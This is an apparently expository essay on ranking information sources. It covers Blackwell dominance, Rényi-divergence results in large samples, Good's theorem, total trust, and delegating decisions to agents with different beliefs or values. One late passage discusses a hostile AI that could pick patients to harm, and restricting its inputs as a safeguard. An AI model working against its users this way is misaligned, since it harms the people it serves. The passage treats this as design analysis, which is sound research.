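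With finitely many signals, some positive share exists exactly when every posterior under $Q$ is an average of posteriors under $P$. With two states, comparing the highest and lowest posteriors is enough. Neither A nor B passes this test against the other. Blackwell's experiment also fails it against the nearly worthless one, as the bet shows, even though its deficiency is tiny.

Kim and Obara also connect their ranking to repeated use. An employer interviews applicants one at a time, using one of two sets of questions, and can hire only once. If one set ranks higher by weighted garbling, it leads to a better hire on average when the pool of applicants is large enough. Uninformative interviews matter less here because the employer can wait for an applicant with a very good result.

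### How two unranked tests become ranked

An agent may observe the same unknown state many times instead of interviewing new people. Combining independent sources preserves rankings, so an experiment that dominates another when each is run once also dominates it when each is run $n$ times. Blackwell asked whether the converse holds, and it doesn't. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) discusses a counterexample by Azrieli, which we can read as two medical tests.

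An all-or-nothing test shows the patient's true condition half of the time and is otherwise blank. A "90% test" always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike. Neither test dominates the other, because the 90% test is better for guessing the condition when half of the patients are sick, but only the all-or-nothing test can establish it with certainty.

Now suppose a doctor can repeat either test $n$ times on the same patient, with errors that are independent given the patient's condition. The all-or-nothing test leaves the doctor guessing only if all $n$ results are blank, which has probability $2^{-n}$. To imitate $n$ results from the 90% test, its owner can copy the right probabilities whenever the condition is known. After $n$ blanks, the owner has to choose the imitated results in the same way for sick and healthy patients. This works exactly when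 the probability of $n$ blanks is no greater than the overlap between the other test's results for the two groups:

$$2^{-n} \le \sum_y \min\{Q^n(y\mid \text{sick}),\, Q^n(y\mid \text{healthy})\},$$

where $Q^n$ stands for $n$ results from the 90% test. Half of each side is the error rate of a doctor who guesses the condition when half of the patients are sick. The all-or-nothing test therefore dominates exactly when its error rate is no higher in this one problem.

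| Repetitions | Error rate, all-or-nothing test | Error rate, 90% test | Does the all-or-nothing test dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 1.56% | 0.86% | No |
| 6 | 0.78% | 0.86% | Yes |
| 7 | 0.39% | 0.27% | No |
| 8 | 0.20% | 0.27% | Yes |
| 9 | 0.098% | 0.089% | No |
| 10 | 0.049% | 0.089% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.024% | 0.030% | Yes |

The all-or-nothing test always dominates from ten repetitions on. Before that, whether it dominates alternates, because an even number of results from the 90% test can tie, so the last result doesn't reduce that test's error rate. Each repetition halves the all-or-nothing test's error rate, while in the long run it multiplies the 90% test's error rate by about 0.6.

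When half of the patients are sick, one all-or-nothing test lowers entropy by 0.50 bits and one 90% test lowers it by 0.53 bits, so a single comparison of entropy would have given the opposite ranking.

### The theorem for two states

Mu and colleagues found a general condition for this kind of reversal. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For states 0 and 1 and a positive number $t$ other than 1, the divergence of order $t$ is

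$$R_t(P_1\,\|\,P_0) = \frac{1}{t-1}\log \sum_x P(x\mid 1)^t\, P(x\mid 0)^{1-t}.$$

At $t=1$ we take the limit, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of state 1 when state 1 is true. Higher orders give more weight to rare signals with strong evidence. Swapping the states gives a second set of divergences, $R_t(P_0\,\|\,P_1)$.

The theorem concerns experiments in which no signal can make one state arbitrarily more likely than the other. It also requires the strongest evidence for each state to differ between $P$ and $Q$. Under these conditions, $P$ dominates $Q$ at every large enough sample size if and only if $P$ has the higher Rényi divergence at every order, in both directions. Checking orders of 1/2 and above is enough.

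The short half of the proof uses the fact that divergences add up over independent observations, so a sample of $n$ observations has $n$ times the divergence of a single one. Each divergence also rises with the experiment's value in a particular decision problem, so if $P$ dominates $Q$ at some sample size $n$, the divergences of $P$'s sample are at least as high as those of $Q$'s. Dividing by $n$ gives the same ranking for a single observation.

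For the other half, Mu and colleagues use the fact that the log-likelihood ratios of independent observations also add up. By the theory of large deviations, unusual totals become rare as $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on the divergences. If $P$'s divergences are all larger, its samples give stronger evidence for the true state at every cut-off once $n$ is large enough. The proof also gives a sufficient sample size, which Mu and colleagues describe as far from tight.

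The all-or-nothing test exceeds the limit on signal strength because it can prove that a patient is sick. Mu and colleagues show that the theorem still holds even if only the weaker experiment meets this limit. For Azrieli's family of tests, they prove that comparing divergences of order 1/2 is enough. Using natural logarithms, the divergences are 1.39 for the all-or-nothing test and 1.02 for the 90% test.

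Their ratio, about 1.36, also gives the rate at which all-or-nothing tests can replace 90% tests. In large samples, 100 all-or-nothing tests are at least as useful as roughly 135 of the 90% tests for any decision. In general, Mu and colleagues calculate this rate from the order and direction in which $P$'s lead is smallest.

The condition on the strongest evidence matters too. In large samples, a test that is blank half of the time and otherwise right 87.5% of the time dominates a test that is right 75% of the time, though it does not with a single observation. If both tests gain an extra result that is 100 times as likely for sick patients as for healthy ones, and this result is rare enough, the test with blanks still has higher divergences but no longer dominates at any sample size. Some doctors require odds of disease so high that at least $n-1$ of $n$ results must be the rare one. If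 exactly $n-1$ are, the decision depends on the remaining result, and the 75% test is better for a decision based on a single result. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) finds that Rényi divergences of order 1/2 and above settle the two-state comparison if imitation is allowed a small error that vanishes as the sample grows.

Some pairs stay unranked however many observations we take. An alarm from B multiplies the odds of disease by 6, while an alarm from A multiplies them by only 9/4. Silence from A divides the odds by 6, while silence from B divides them by only 9/4. For every number $n$ of independent readings, A can therefore produce stronger evidence of health than B can, and B can produce stronger evidence of disease, so neither ranks above the other.

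The theorem also applies to a single observation when the user has another source of information. Mu and colleagues show that, under the theorem's conditions, $P$ has the higher divergences exactly when there is an independent source $R$ such that $P$ and $R$ together dominate $Q$ and $R$ together. This can happen even if $P$ alone does not dominate $Q$.

All of this assumes independent observations of the same state. If an AI system misreads a scan because of something unusual in the patient's anatomy, it may make the same mistake on ten more runs. A record of ten different patients doesn't meet the assumption either, since each has their own condition.

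### Letting the sample size depend on the problem

In 2002 Moscarini and Smith proposed an ordering for large samples that ranks one experiment above another if, once there are enough observations, it is better in every decision problem with finitely many actions. The number needed may differ between problems, whereas large-sample dominance requires a single number that works for all of them.

For two states, Moscarini and Smith's ordering depends on a single "efficiency index",

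$$\min_{0<t<1}\sum_x P(x\mid 0)^t\,P(x\mid 1)^{1-t},$$

where a lower index is better. It is 0.5 for the all-or-nothing test and 0.6 for the 90% test, the same factors by which repetition reduces their error rates.

Mu and colleagues use two experiments to show how the two orderings differ. A balanced test is right for two thirds of sick patients and two thirds of healthy ones. A lenient test is positive for eight ninths of the sick and six ninths of the healthy. The balanced test has the lower, and therefore better, index (0.943 against 0.962), so with enough repetitions it does better in any given problem. But a single negative result from the lenient test is stronger evidence of health, because it multiplies the odds of health by 3, compared with 2 for the balanced test.

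Suppose half of the patients are sick, and a doctor will send a patient home only if the odds of health are at least 10,000 to 1. Ten negative results from the balanced test give odds of only 1,024 to 1, so ten repetitions are never enough. Ten from the lenient test give 59,049 to 1, which is enough. With more repetitions the balanced test can reach the threshold, and it eventually becomes the better test for this doctor. But at every sample size $n$, a doctor whose threshold lies between $2^n$ and $3^n$ would do better with the lenient test, so the balanced test never dominates in large samples.

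A hospital that knows its thresholds and can repeat a test often enough should use Moscarini and Smith's ordering. A developer needs dominance when selling unknown users a system that takes ten readings. Mu and colleagues show that, apart from special cases their theorem leaves out, Moscarini and Smith's ordering agrees with large-sample dominance if we allow problems with infinitely many actions, which can include a suitable threshold for every $n$.

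### A counterexample with three states

With more than two states, the divergences need a power for each state. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, write them as

$$D_\alpha(P) = \frac{1}{\max_k \alpha_k - 1}\,\log \sum_x \prod_k P(x\mid k)^{\alpha_k}.$$

The powers $\alpha_k$ sum to one. Either all of them are at least 0 and below 1, or one is above 1 and the rest are zero or negative. Mu and colleagues, again assuming that the strongest evidence differs between the experiments for every pair of states, proved that $P$ can dominate in large samples only if it is ahead for every such choice of powers and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of states. They conjectured that these conditions are also sufficient.

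Farooq and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, in which $P$ must also be strictly ahead on the limits of these divergences as the powers grow. They wrote that they didn't know whether any pair met the conjecture's conditions but not theirs. *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extended their result to more general signals, including continuous ones such as risk scores.

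In September 2026 Liu refuted the conjecture with a pair of experiments that have three states and two signals:

| State | First signal under $P$ | Second signal under $P$ | First signal under $Q$ | Second signal under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

$P$ meets every condition of the conjecture but doesn't dominate $Q$ at any sample size. Liu checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

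We can check the single-observation case by hand. Under $P$, the probabilities in state 0 are the average of those in states 1 and 2, since $(1/5+4/5)/2 = 1/2$. Garbling preserves averages, so any garbling of $P$ has the same property. Under $Q$, the average for the first signal is $(2/5+11/15)/2 = 17/30$, not 1/2. So no garbling of $P$ can produce $Q$.

Larger samples need a different argument. For each possible sample, $r_1$ is its probability in state 1 divided by its probability in state 0, and $r_2$ is its probability in state 2 divided by its probability in state 0. For one observation from $P$, the pair $(r_1, r_2)$ is $(2/5, 8/5)$ or $(8/5, 2/5)$, and the product is 16/25 either way. Every sample of $n$ observations from $P$ therefore lies on the curve $r_1 r_2 = (16/25)^n$. A sample of $n$ second signals from $Q$ has ratios $(6/5)^n$ and $(8/15)^n$, so it lies on the same curve.

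If $Q$'s sample came from garbling $P$'s, its ratios would be an average of the ratios of $P$'s samples. Because the curve bends, an average of different points on it lies above the curve, so some sample from $P$ would need exactly the same ratios as $Q$'s, including $r_1 = 6^n/5^n$. But for samples from $P$, $r_1$ is a power of 2 divided by $5^n$, and $6^n$ is not a power of 2 because it is divisible by 3.

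This doesn't contradict Farooq and colleagues' theorem. One of their limiting divergences depends on the largest value of $P(x\mid 0)/\sqrt{P(x\mid 1)P(x\mid 2)}$ over the signals. That maximum is 5/4 for both experiments, so $P$ isn't strictly better on that divergence. Liu's pair therefore also answers their question about whether the two versions differ.

$P$ is still close to dominating $Q$. The deficiency is 1/30 for one observation and falls towards zero in larger samples, because enough observations from $P$ almost always reveal the state. Another theorem of Farooq and colleagues implies that we can find an experiment as close to $Q$ as we like that $P$ dominates when both are combined with the same suitably chosen independent source.

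### Decisions repeated over time

So far the agent has collected all its observations before deciding. If it has to decide while information is still arriving, early information helps with more decisions. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2023) compares two sources for someone who faces the same decision in two equally weighted periods. One source gives no information in the first period and reveals the state in the second. The other gives a signal in the first period that is right with probability 7/12, and nothing in the second.

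We can turn this into a single decision by choosing one of the two periods at random, because the expected payoff in that period equals the average payoff over both. The late source is then an all-or-nothing test that is blank half of the time, and the early source is a test that is right 7/12 of the time. By the earlier rule for blanks, the late source dominates if its blank rate is at most twice the early source's error rate, which is 5/6. Its blank rate is 1/2, so it is better for every decision that the person might face in both periods.

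With unequal weights, the late source is better in every problem as long as the second period has at least 1/6 of the total weight. Suppose instead that the decisions continue forever, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. The late source still dominates if it gives no information for the first 17 periods and then reveals the state, since the later periods have about 16.7% of the total weight. If the early signal is right 90% of the time, the late source dominates only if it gives no information for at most two periods before revealing the state.

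Renou and Venel prove this for any number of periods and any fixed weights. Each source defines an experiment in which a period is drawn at random according to the weights, and the agent sees which period it is and everything the source has revealed by then. One source is at least as good as the other in every discounted problem exactly when its experiment dominates the other's in Blackwell's sense.

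The late source can make up for a poor start only because the decision is the same in each period. If the decisions may differ, a source must be at least as informative as the other by every date to be at least as good for everyone. The late source is less informative in the first period, so someone whose only important decision comes then would prefer the early one.

An agent's decisions can also affect what it learns. A seller, for example, may observe demand only at the prices it charges. Renou and Venel extend their comparison to such cases by treating the price as a variable that the seller controls. A general ranking then has to hold for every way the seller's decisions might determine the price.

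## Handing decisions to an agent with different values or options

Suppose a gambler can bet \$1 at even odds on a horse that she thinks has a 50% chance of winning. She can first listen to a tipster, who forecasts a win half of the time. If she thinks the horse's chance is 70% after a forecast of a win and 30% after a forecast of a loss, she will bet only when the tipster forecasts a win, and the tip is worth 20 cents to her on average. A tipster who is usually wrong is worth just as much, because if the two chances are swapped, she can bet when the tipster forecasts a loss.

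If she has to let the tipster decide whether to bet, then on average the good tipster still earns her 20 cents, but the bad one loses her 20 cents. Handing over the decision can make her worse off, which extra information can't do as long as she makes the decision herself.

### Good's theorem

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, use a racing tip to explain a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. If $p(x)$ is the probability of signal $x$, the theorem says that

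$$\sum_x p(x)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x].$$

On the left side, she picks the best action after each signal, while on the right she picks one action for all signals because she decides without the information. The left side can't be smaller, because she could pick that same action after every signal. In Blackwell's terms, having no signal is a garbling of any signal.

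The idea is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes looking doesn't change the facts. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates this assumption, because the test uses up the match. The proof also assumes the decision-maker is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.

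Ahmed and Salow question another assumption, that a person always knows exactly what she has learned. Suppose a clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a glance tells her where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she thinks an even number is 67% likely, although the hand is on an odd one. The same thing happens at every position, so the glance always makes her favour the wrong answer. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns \$1 if it wins, she will always buy the losing bet after looking, so she would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way, since someone who knew she had learned exactly "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53.

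### Total trust

Good's theorem compares a person with her own better-informed self. We can also compare her with any other agent that might choose for her. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent has the same payoffs but different beliefs, which she doesn't know. They ask when, in every decision problem, she would be at least as well off letting the agent choose as choosing herself.

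Let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be her own expectation and $\mathbb{E}(X)$ the agent's expectation of some quantity $X$. She totally trusts the agent if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big] \ge t \quad\text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every number } t.$$

In other words, if she learned only that the agent expected $X$ to be at least $t$, she would expect $X$ to be at least $t$ too. Applying the condition to $-X$ gives the same rule for "at most". Dorst and colleagues prove that she is willing to delegate every decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

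Herrmann, Qian and colleagues give an example in which a person thinks two states, $a$ and $b$, are equally likely. An agent's probability for $a$ is 80% when $a$ is true and 10% when $b$ is true. The person must choose between a bet that pays 1 in $a$ and −1 in $b$, and the opposite bet. She expects 0 from either bet. The agent expects 0.6 from the first bet when $a$ is true and 0.8 from the second when $b$ is true, so if she lets it choose, it always picks the winning bet and earns her 1.

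She totally trusts this agent. Suppose a quantity is larger in $a$, and she learns that the agent expects it to be at least $t$. If the agent expects this only in $a$, she learns that the state is $a$, where the quantity is at least as large as the agent expects. If the agent expects this in both states, she learns nothing, but her own even-odds average is higher than the agent's expectation in $b$, so it is also at least $t$. The same argument works for quantities that are larger in $b$.

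Total trust doesn't require her to adopt the agent's beliefs. If she learned that the agent gave $a$ a probability of 80%, she would be certain of $a$, because the agent has that belief only when $a$ is true. The agent can't draw this conclusion because it isn't certain what its own beliefs are. Under earlier theories of deference, she would copy an expert's probabilities, which doesn't work for experts like this one.

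An agent that gives the true state only a 20% chance would always pick the losing bet, so she shouldn't delegate to it. Her later self in the clock example is such an agent.

### Why the theorem holds

To prove one direction, suppose total trust fails for some $X$ and $t$, so that on learning that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she would still expect it to be less than $t$. Now suppose she faces a choice between $X$ and a fixed payment just below $t$. The agent would take $X$ whenever it expects at least $t$, and in those cases she would rather have the payment. She therefore expects to do better by taking the payment herself than by letting the agent choose.

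For the other direction, suppose she totally trusts the agent but expects a higher payoff from some option $O$ than from the agent's policy. The difference she expects can't exceed the largest difference the agent might expect, so in some belief state the agent expects $O$ to beat its own policy. It can expect this only because it is unsure of its own beliefs, and so of what it will choose.

Among all belief states and options, find the largest such expected advantage, $m$. The option must be the agent's favourite in that belief state, because a better option would have a larger advantage. So whenever the agent expects this option to beat its policy by $m$, it chooses the option, and the actual advantage is 0. Learning that the agent expects at least $m$ would therefore lead her to expect 0, which contradicts total trust. (The full proof also deals with ties.)

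A person can follow an agent's lead on the probability of every event and still expect to lose by delegating to it. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which she gives three states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states. The agent always accepts the bet because it expects a gain in every one of its possible belief states. By her own probabilities, the expected payoff is −0.26.

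### Trust on one question

Few people would let a weather forecaster manage their investments. The blog post *Local Trust* applies total trust to a single question, using a forecaster who gives four different probabilities of rain:

| Forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

The forecaster is overconfident when she says 75%. But across all the days when she says at least 75%, it rains exactly 75% of the time, because her perfect forecasts make up for the overconfident ones. Anyone who knows only that it rains on 40% of days would do at least as well letting her make any decision that depends only on rain as making it themselves. For a question with two answers, this is equivalent to the condition that no user who trusts the forecasts would do better by ignoring them.

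Hearing the forecast and then deciding is even better than letting the forecaster decide. Suppose acting is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 74%, and the gain from acting is the chance of rain minus 74%. Someone deciding without the forecast never acts and gains 0. If the forecaster decides, she acts on forecasts of 75% and 100%, for an average gain of 0.004. Someone who hears the forecast and knows the table acts only on 100%, and gains 0.017.

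Good's theorem implies that people do at least as well by hearing the agent's opinion and then deciding as they do by delegating, since they can always copy the agent's choice. Delegation is therefore mainly worth considering when people can't get that opinion or don't have time to use it.

### When the agent has different values

Herrmann and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that may want something else. Call each combination of beliefs and values that the agent might have a type. Let $u$ be the person's utility and $V$ the agent's. Under the assumptions below, she is willing to delegate every decision exactly when, for every type and every pair of acts $a$ and $b$,

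$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a)\mid \text{type}] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(b)\mid \text{type}] \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{type}}[V(a)] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{type}}[V(b)].$$

If she learned the agent's type, she would have to find that the agent shared all her strict preferences. So whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must think that event at least as likely as the other once she knows the type.

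The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, unlike the agent in the two-state example.
- Acts can be combined, so that if $a$ and $b$ are available, so is "do $a$ if it rains and $b$ if it doesn't", and likewise for every other event.
- There are two consequences, one better for her than the other, that she can get for certain by choosing suitable acts.
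- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it might choose either.

The proof turns any disagreement between the agent and the person delegating into a problem in which delegation does harm. Suppose that for one type of agent, she would prefer $a$ but the agent prefers $b$. We can construct two new acts that match $a$ and $b$ if the agent is of that type and are identical to each other otherwise. The agent knows its type, so if it is of that type it picks the version of $b$, and she would have done better by picking the version of $a$ herself.

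Even a small difference in values can create such a problem. Suppose a clinic counts a missed disease as five times as bad as a false alarm, and an agent that reads system A's alarms counts it as four times as bad. The clinic wants to treat when the probability of disease is above 1/6, and the agent when it is above 1/5. The probability is 69% when system A raises an alarm and 14% when it doesn't, so the two always agree and the clinic loses nothing by delegating. If the agent also handles a patient with an 18% chance of disease, it will send the patient home. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the clinic's expected loss is then 0.90, compared with 0.82 if the patient were treated.

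Herrmann and colleagues call willingness to delegate every possible problem "universal delegation", and suggest that its strict conditions help explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI systems. The theorem gives only limited support for this. When the conditions fail, there is at least one problem that the person delegating would do better to decide herself, but that problem may be rare or contrived, and she may still gain on average from delegating.

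### Delegating only bets on rain

Delegation for a stated family of problems requires much less agreement. Herrmann and colleagues call this "context-specific" delegation. Suppose a person gives rain a 50% chance, and someone will offer her a bet that costs $x$ and returns 1 if it rains. She doesn't know $x$ in advance. The agent shares her values and gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance. She considers the agent so underconfident that she is sure it will rain if the agent says 60% and sure it won't if the agent says 40%.

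| Price of the bet | She decides | The agent decides | She hears the agent's probability, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts exactly when it is going to rain, which is ideal. At lower prices it always accepts and at higher prices it always refuses, just as she would have. So delegating is right whatever the price, even though the two would disagree about some bets. If the price is 0.9 and she learns that the agent has said 60%, she will want to accept, while the agent refuses.

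This is consistent with the theorem, because the family of problems is too narrow to satisfy its second assumption. Suppose we add a bet, priced at 0.9, that the bookmaker cancels unless the agent's probability is 60%. She expects to gain 0.05 from it, but the agent would turn it down. If she might face this bet too, she can no longer delegate every decision to the agent.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a person who can make a two-way choice herself, using an algorithm's prediction, or leave it to an agent with private information and possibly different aims. In Xu's model, delegation is best exactly when she would make the same choice as the agent if she had its information. In general, such agreement is enough to justify delegation but isn't always necessary. At a price of 0.55, a person who left her bets on rain to the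 forecaster with four probabilities would gain 0.08 on average, compared with 0 if she decided alone. At 0.74 she would still gain 0.004, even though she would reject the forecaster's choice if she heard "75%".

### Averaging over likely problems

Someone who doesn't know which problem will come up can also delegate because the agent does better on average. Herrmann and colleagues work this out for gambles that the decision maker can accept or reject, where rejecting always pays 0. An error is accepting a gamble that loses or rejecting one that would have won. If $g_s$ is what gamble $g$ pays in state $s$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of gambles, a policy's expected loss is

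$$L = \sum_s \pi(s)\int_{\text{errors in } s} |g_s|\,d\mu(g).$$

If she and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's loss is no higher than hers. This is the same as comparing expected payoffs, because a policy's expected payoff equals the total available winnings minus its loss.

In their first worked example, Bob's better information gives Alice a reason to let him decide, but his different values give her a reason not to. Alice can leave a box shut and get 0, or open it and get −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Bob has learned one amount that isn't in the box. But if he opens it, his own payoff is equally likely to be 4 more or 3 less than Alice's, and she doesn't know which.

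| What Bob knows | Alice's expected payoff if he opens | Does he open with +4? | Does he open with −3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't −5 | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| It isn't 3 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| It isn't 8 | −1 | Yes | No |

On her own, Alice always opens the box and expects a payoff of 2. With +4, Bob always opens it too, so she still expects 2. With −3, he opens it only when he knows the −5 is elsewhere, and she expects 11/6. Her expected payoff from delegating is the average of these, 23/12 or about 1.92, which is slightly less than 2, so she should decide for herself. The 2025 preprint gives Bob a much worse score than Alice, −11/12 against −2 (lower is better), but the total behind Bob's score includes only six of the eight gains listed in the paper's state-by-state table.

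If Bob had no bias, he would open the box in the first two cases, and Alice would expect 7/3. His information is therefore worth up to 1/3 to her, and his bias lowers her expected payoff by 5/12. If his extra payoff from opening were between −1.5 and 1, he would make the same choices as an unbiased Bob, so Alice should delegate to him even though he wants something slightly different. He would still be a poor choice for a decision where a small bias could change what he does.

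### Problems that only the agent can reach

An AI system with wider reach may also face different problems than its user does. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as possibilities.

In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice encounters only three kinds of box, all equally often, and Bob encounters five, also equally often.

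| Possible contents | Expected payoff with the best choice | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | 0 (left shut) | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice's choices earn an average of 2/3 per box, and Bob's earn 1.9. She would therefore gain from letting him decide even if he wanted some of the earnings for himself, as long as he kept less than about 1.23 per box. Even a hostile agent can be worth using if its worst option is better for the user than anything she could get alone. Suppose Bob wants to pay Alice as little as possible but has to pay her either 5 or 6. If she could get at most 2 alone, she should still use him.

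If Bob's two extra boxes were worthless, his wider reach would lower his average to 0.4 per box, because he can't choose which boxes he meets. Wider reach could never make an agent worse for Alice if the agent shared her beliefs and values and could choose its boxes, because it could ignore the extra ones.

When the two parties face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues compare scores instead of losses. The score is the loss $L$ minus the gains from winning gambles that the decision maker accepts, so a rejected winning gamble counts twice, once as a loss and once as a missing gain. This can give the wrong party the better score. If the worst content in the three-payoff example is −6 instead of −5, Alice expects 1.67 by deciding herself and 1.75 by delegating to Bob, who also has the lower loss (1.92 against 2). Yet Alice has the lower, and therefore better, score (−1.67 against −0.83).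 Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids this problem.

### Agents that aren't Bayesian

All these results assume that both parties are Bayesians who maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context. They argue that the Bayesian model still gives a standard for rational delegation, and that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a transparent, rational agent, it must be harder to justify with an opaque one.

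That reply is reasonable for universal delegation, where an agent has to choose as well as she would in every problem if she knew its type. It doesn't help with the averages, because Bob's value depended on how he would act in each case. For the averages, a user can replace the Bayesian model with a record of what the agent does, as in the earlier comparisons of doctors and AI systems.

A harder objection is that classical Bayesian theory can explain why a person would rely on an agent that has seen more than she has, but not why she would rely on one that is only better at reasoning. *Robust Delegation* (2018), from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, points out that the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. A logically omniscient person could work out any choice that an agent with the same evidence and values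 would make. Yet people often delegate to better reasoners, for example when they give a chess position or a long proof to a computer.

### Unknown problems and unknown aims

The averages also require known distributions of the problems that the person and the agent will face. The agent's distribution is harder to estimate because the more options an agent has beyond its user's, the less the user's experience helps predict the problems the agent will face.

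Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the user learn by trial and error, repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and tracking the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm moved towards the better choice. But small differences take many trials to detect. In the three-payoff example, Alice would need about 27,000 boxes under each arrangement before the true difference of 1/12 was twice its standard error. Herrmann and colleagues also note that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A record from easy problems may not help if the agent later faces problems of a different kind.

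The user may have no good estimate of the agent's aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her objective or works against it, and compares the best and worst cases without giving either a probability. Suppose a treatment helps half of patients by 1 and harms the other half by 1. An AI that can identify who will benefit chooses half of all patients to treat. On average, a friendly AI gains 0.5 per patient and a hostile one loses 0.5. If the designer lets the AI decide for only a tenth of the patients and chooses at random whom to treat among the rest, both figures shrink to 0.05. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when nothing limits what the AI's inputs can reveal about who will benefit, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

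The designer can improve on this by restricting the AI's inputs. In a June 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang find that the best restrictions are lopsided. They may let the AI identify patients the treatment is likely to help, while limiting what it can learn about those the treatment would harm, because a hostile AI could use that information to choose patients to harm.

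## Agents that face other decision makers

A landowner has two plots. One contains ore, but nobody knows which. A mining company offers her a contract that lets it either mine both plots jointly with her or buy one at a fixed price.

| What happens | Company's payoff | Landowner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses to sign | 0 | 1 |
| She signs, and they mine jointly | 2 | 2 |
| She signs, and the company buys the plot with ore | 3 | 0 |
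| She signs, and the company buys the other plot | −1 | 3 |

A company that can't tell the plots apart would earn 1 on average by buying one, so it prefers to mine jointly. The landowner can work this out, so she signs, and both earn 2. If the company gets an AI system that finds the ore from survey data, it will buy the right plot once she has signed and leave her with nothing. If she knows about the system, she refuses to sign, and the company earns 0.

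If the system is right with probability $q$, buying the plot it picks is worth $4q-1$, which is more than 2 when $q$ is above 75%. A company known to have a 70% accurate system therefore earns 2, while one known to have an 80% accurate system earns 0, even though the first system is a garbling of the second.

The company could still ignore its system, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, but the landowner has no reason to believe it will. If she didn't know about the system, the company would earn 3. The company could also avoid the problem by offering a contract without the option to buy, so a well-informed agent can gain from having fewer options.

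### News that everyone hears

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considered a model where people can only trade goods that they will have anyway. He concluded that a community in this model should pay nothing to have all its members learn at once which future state will occur.

Such news can leave everyone worse off by preventing insurance. Suppose a storm will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, with equal probability. Each harvest is worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of income. If they agree in advance to share what is left, each is sure of 50, for a utility of 7.07. If a public forecast first reveals whose harvest will fail, the other farmer won't agree to share. Each farmer then has an even chance of 100 or nothing, for an expected utility of 5, the same as from a certain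 income of 25. Before the forecast, each would therefore pay up to 25 to stop its publication.

The forecast does no harm if the farmers hear it after they have signed the agreement. An early forecast can also be worth having if they can act on it. In this example, it makes both farmers better off on average if it lets the unlucky one save more than about 17% of the harvest, though signing first and then hearing the forecast would be better still.

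### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as a simple model of an attacker and a defender, one player's gain is the other's loss. Better information can't hurt the player who receives it, even if the opponent knows about it. The value of the game to a player is the most they can guarantee against the opponent's best reply. A player with extra information can still use every strategy that was available without it, so this guarantee can't fall. The mining example isn't zero-sum, because refusing to sign lowers the total payoff from 4 to 1.

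Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found when one situation is at least as good as another for a player in every such game. Let $u$ and $v$ each give the joint probabilities of the state and both players' signals. In the notation of Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, player 1 does at least as well under $u$ as under $v$ in every zero-sum game exactly when there are garblings $q_1$ and $q_2$ with

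$$q_1.u = v.q_2.$$

Here $q_1$ adds noise to player 1's signal under $u$, and $q_2$ adds noise to player 2's signal under $v$. One direction is easy to prove. The first change can't help player 1 and the second can't hurt, so

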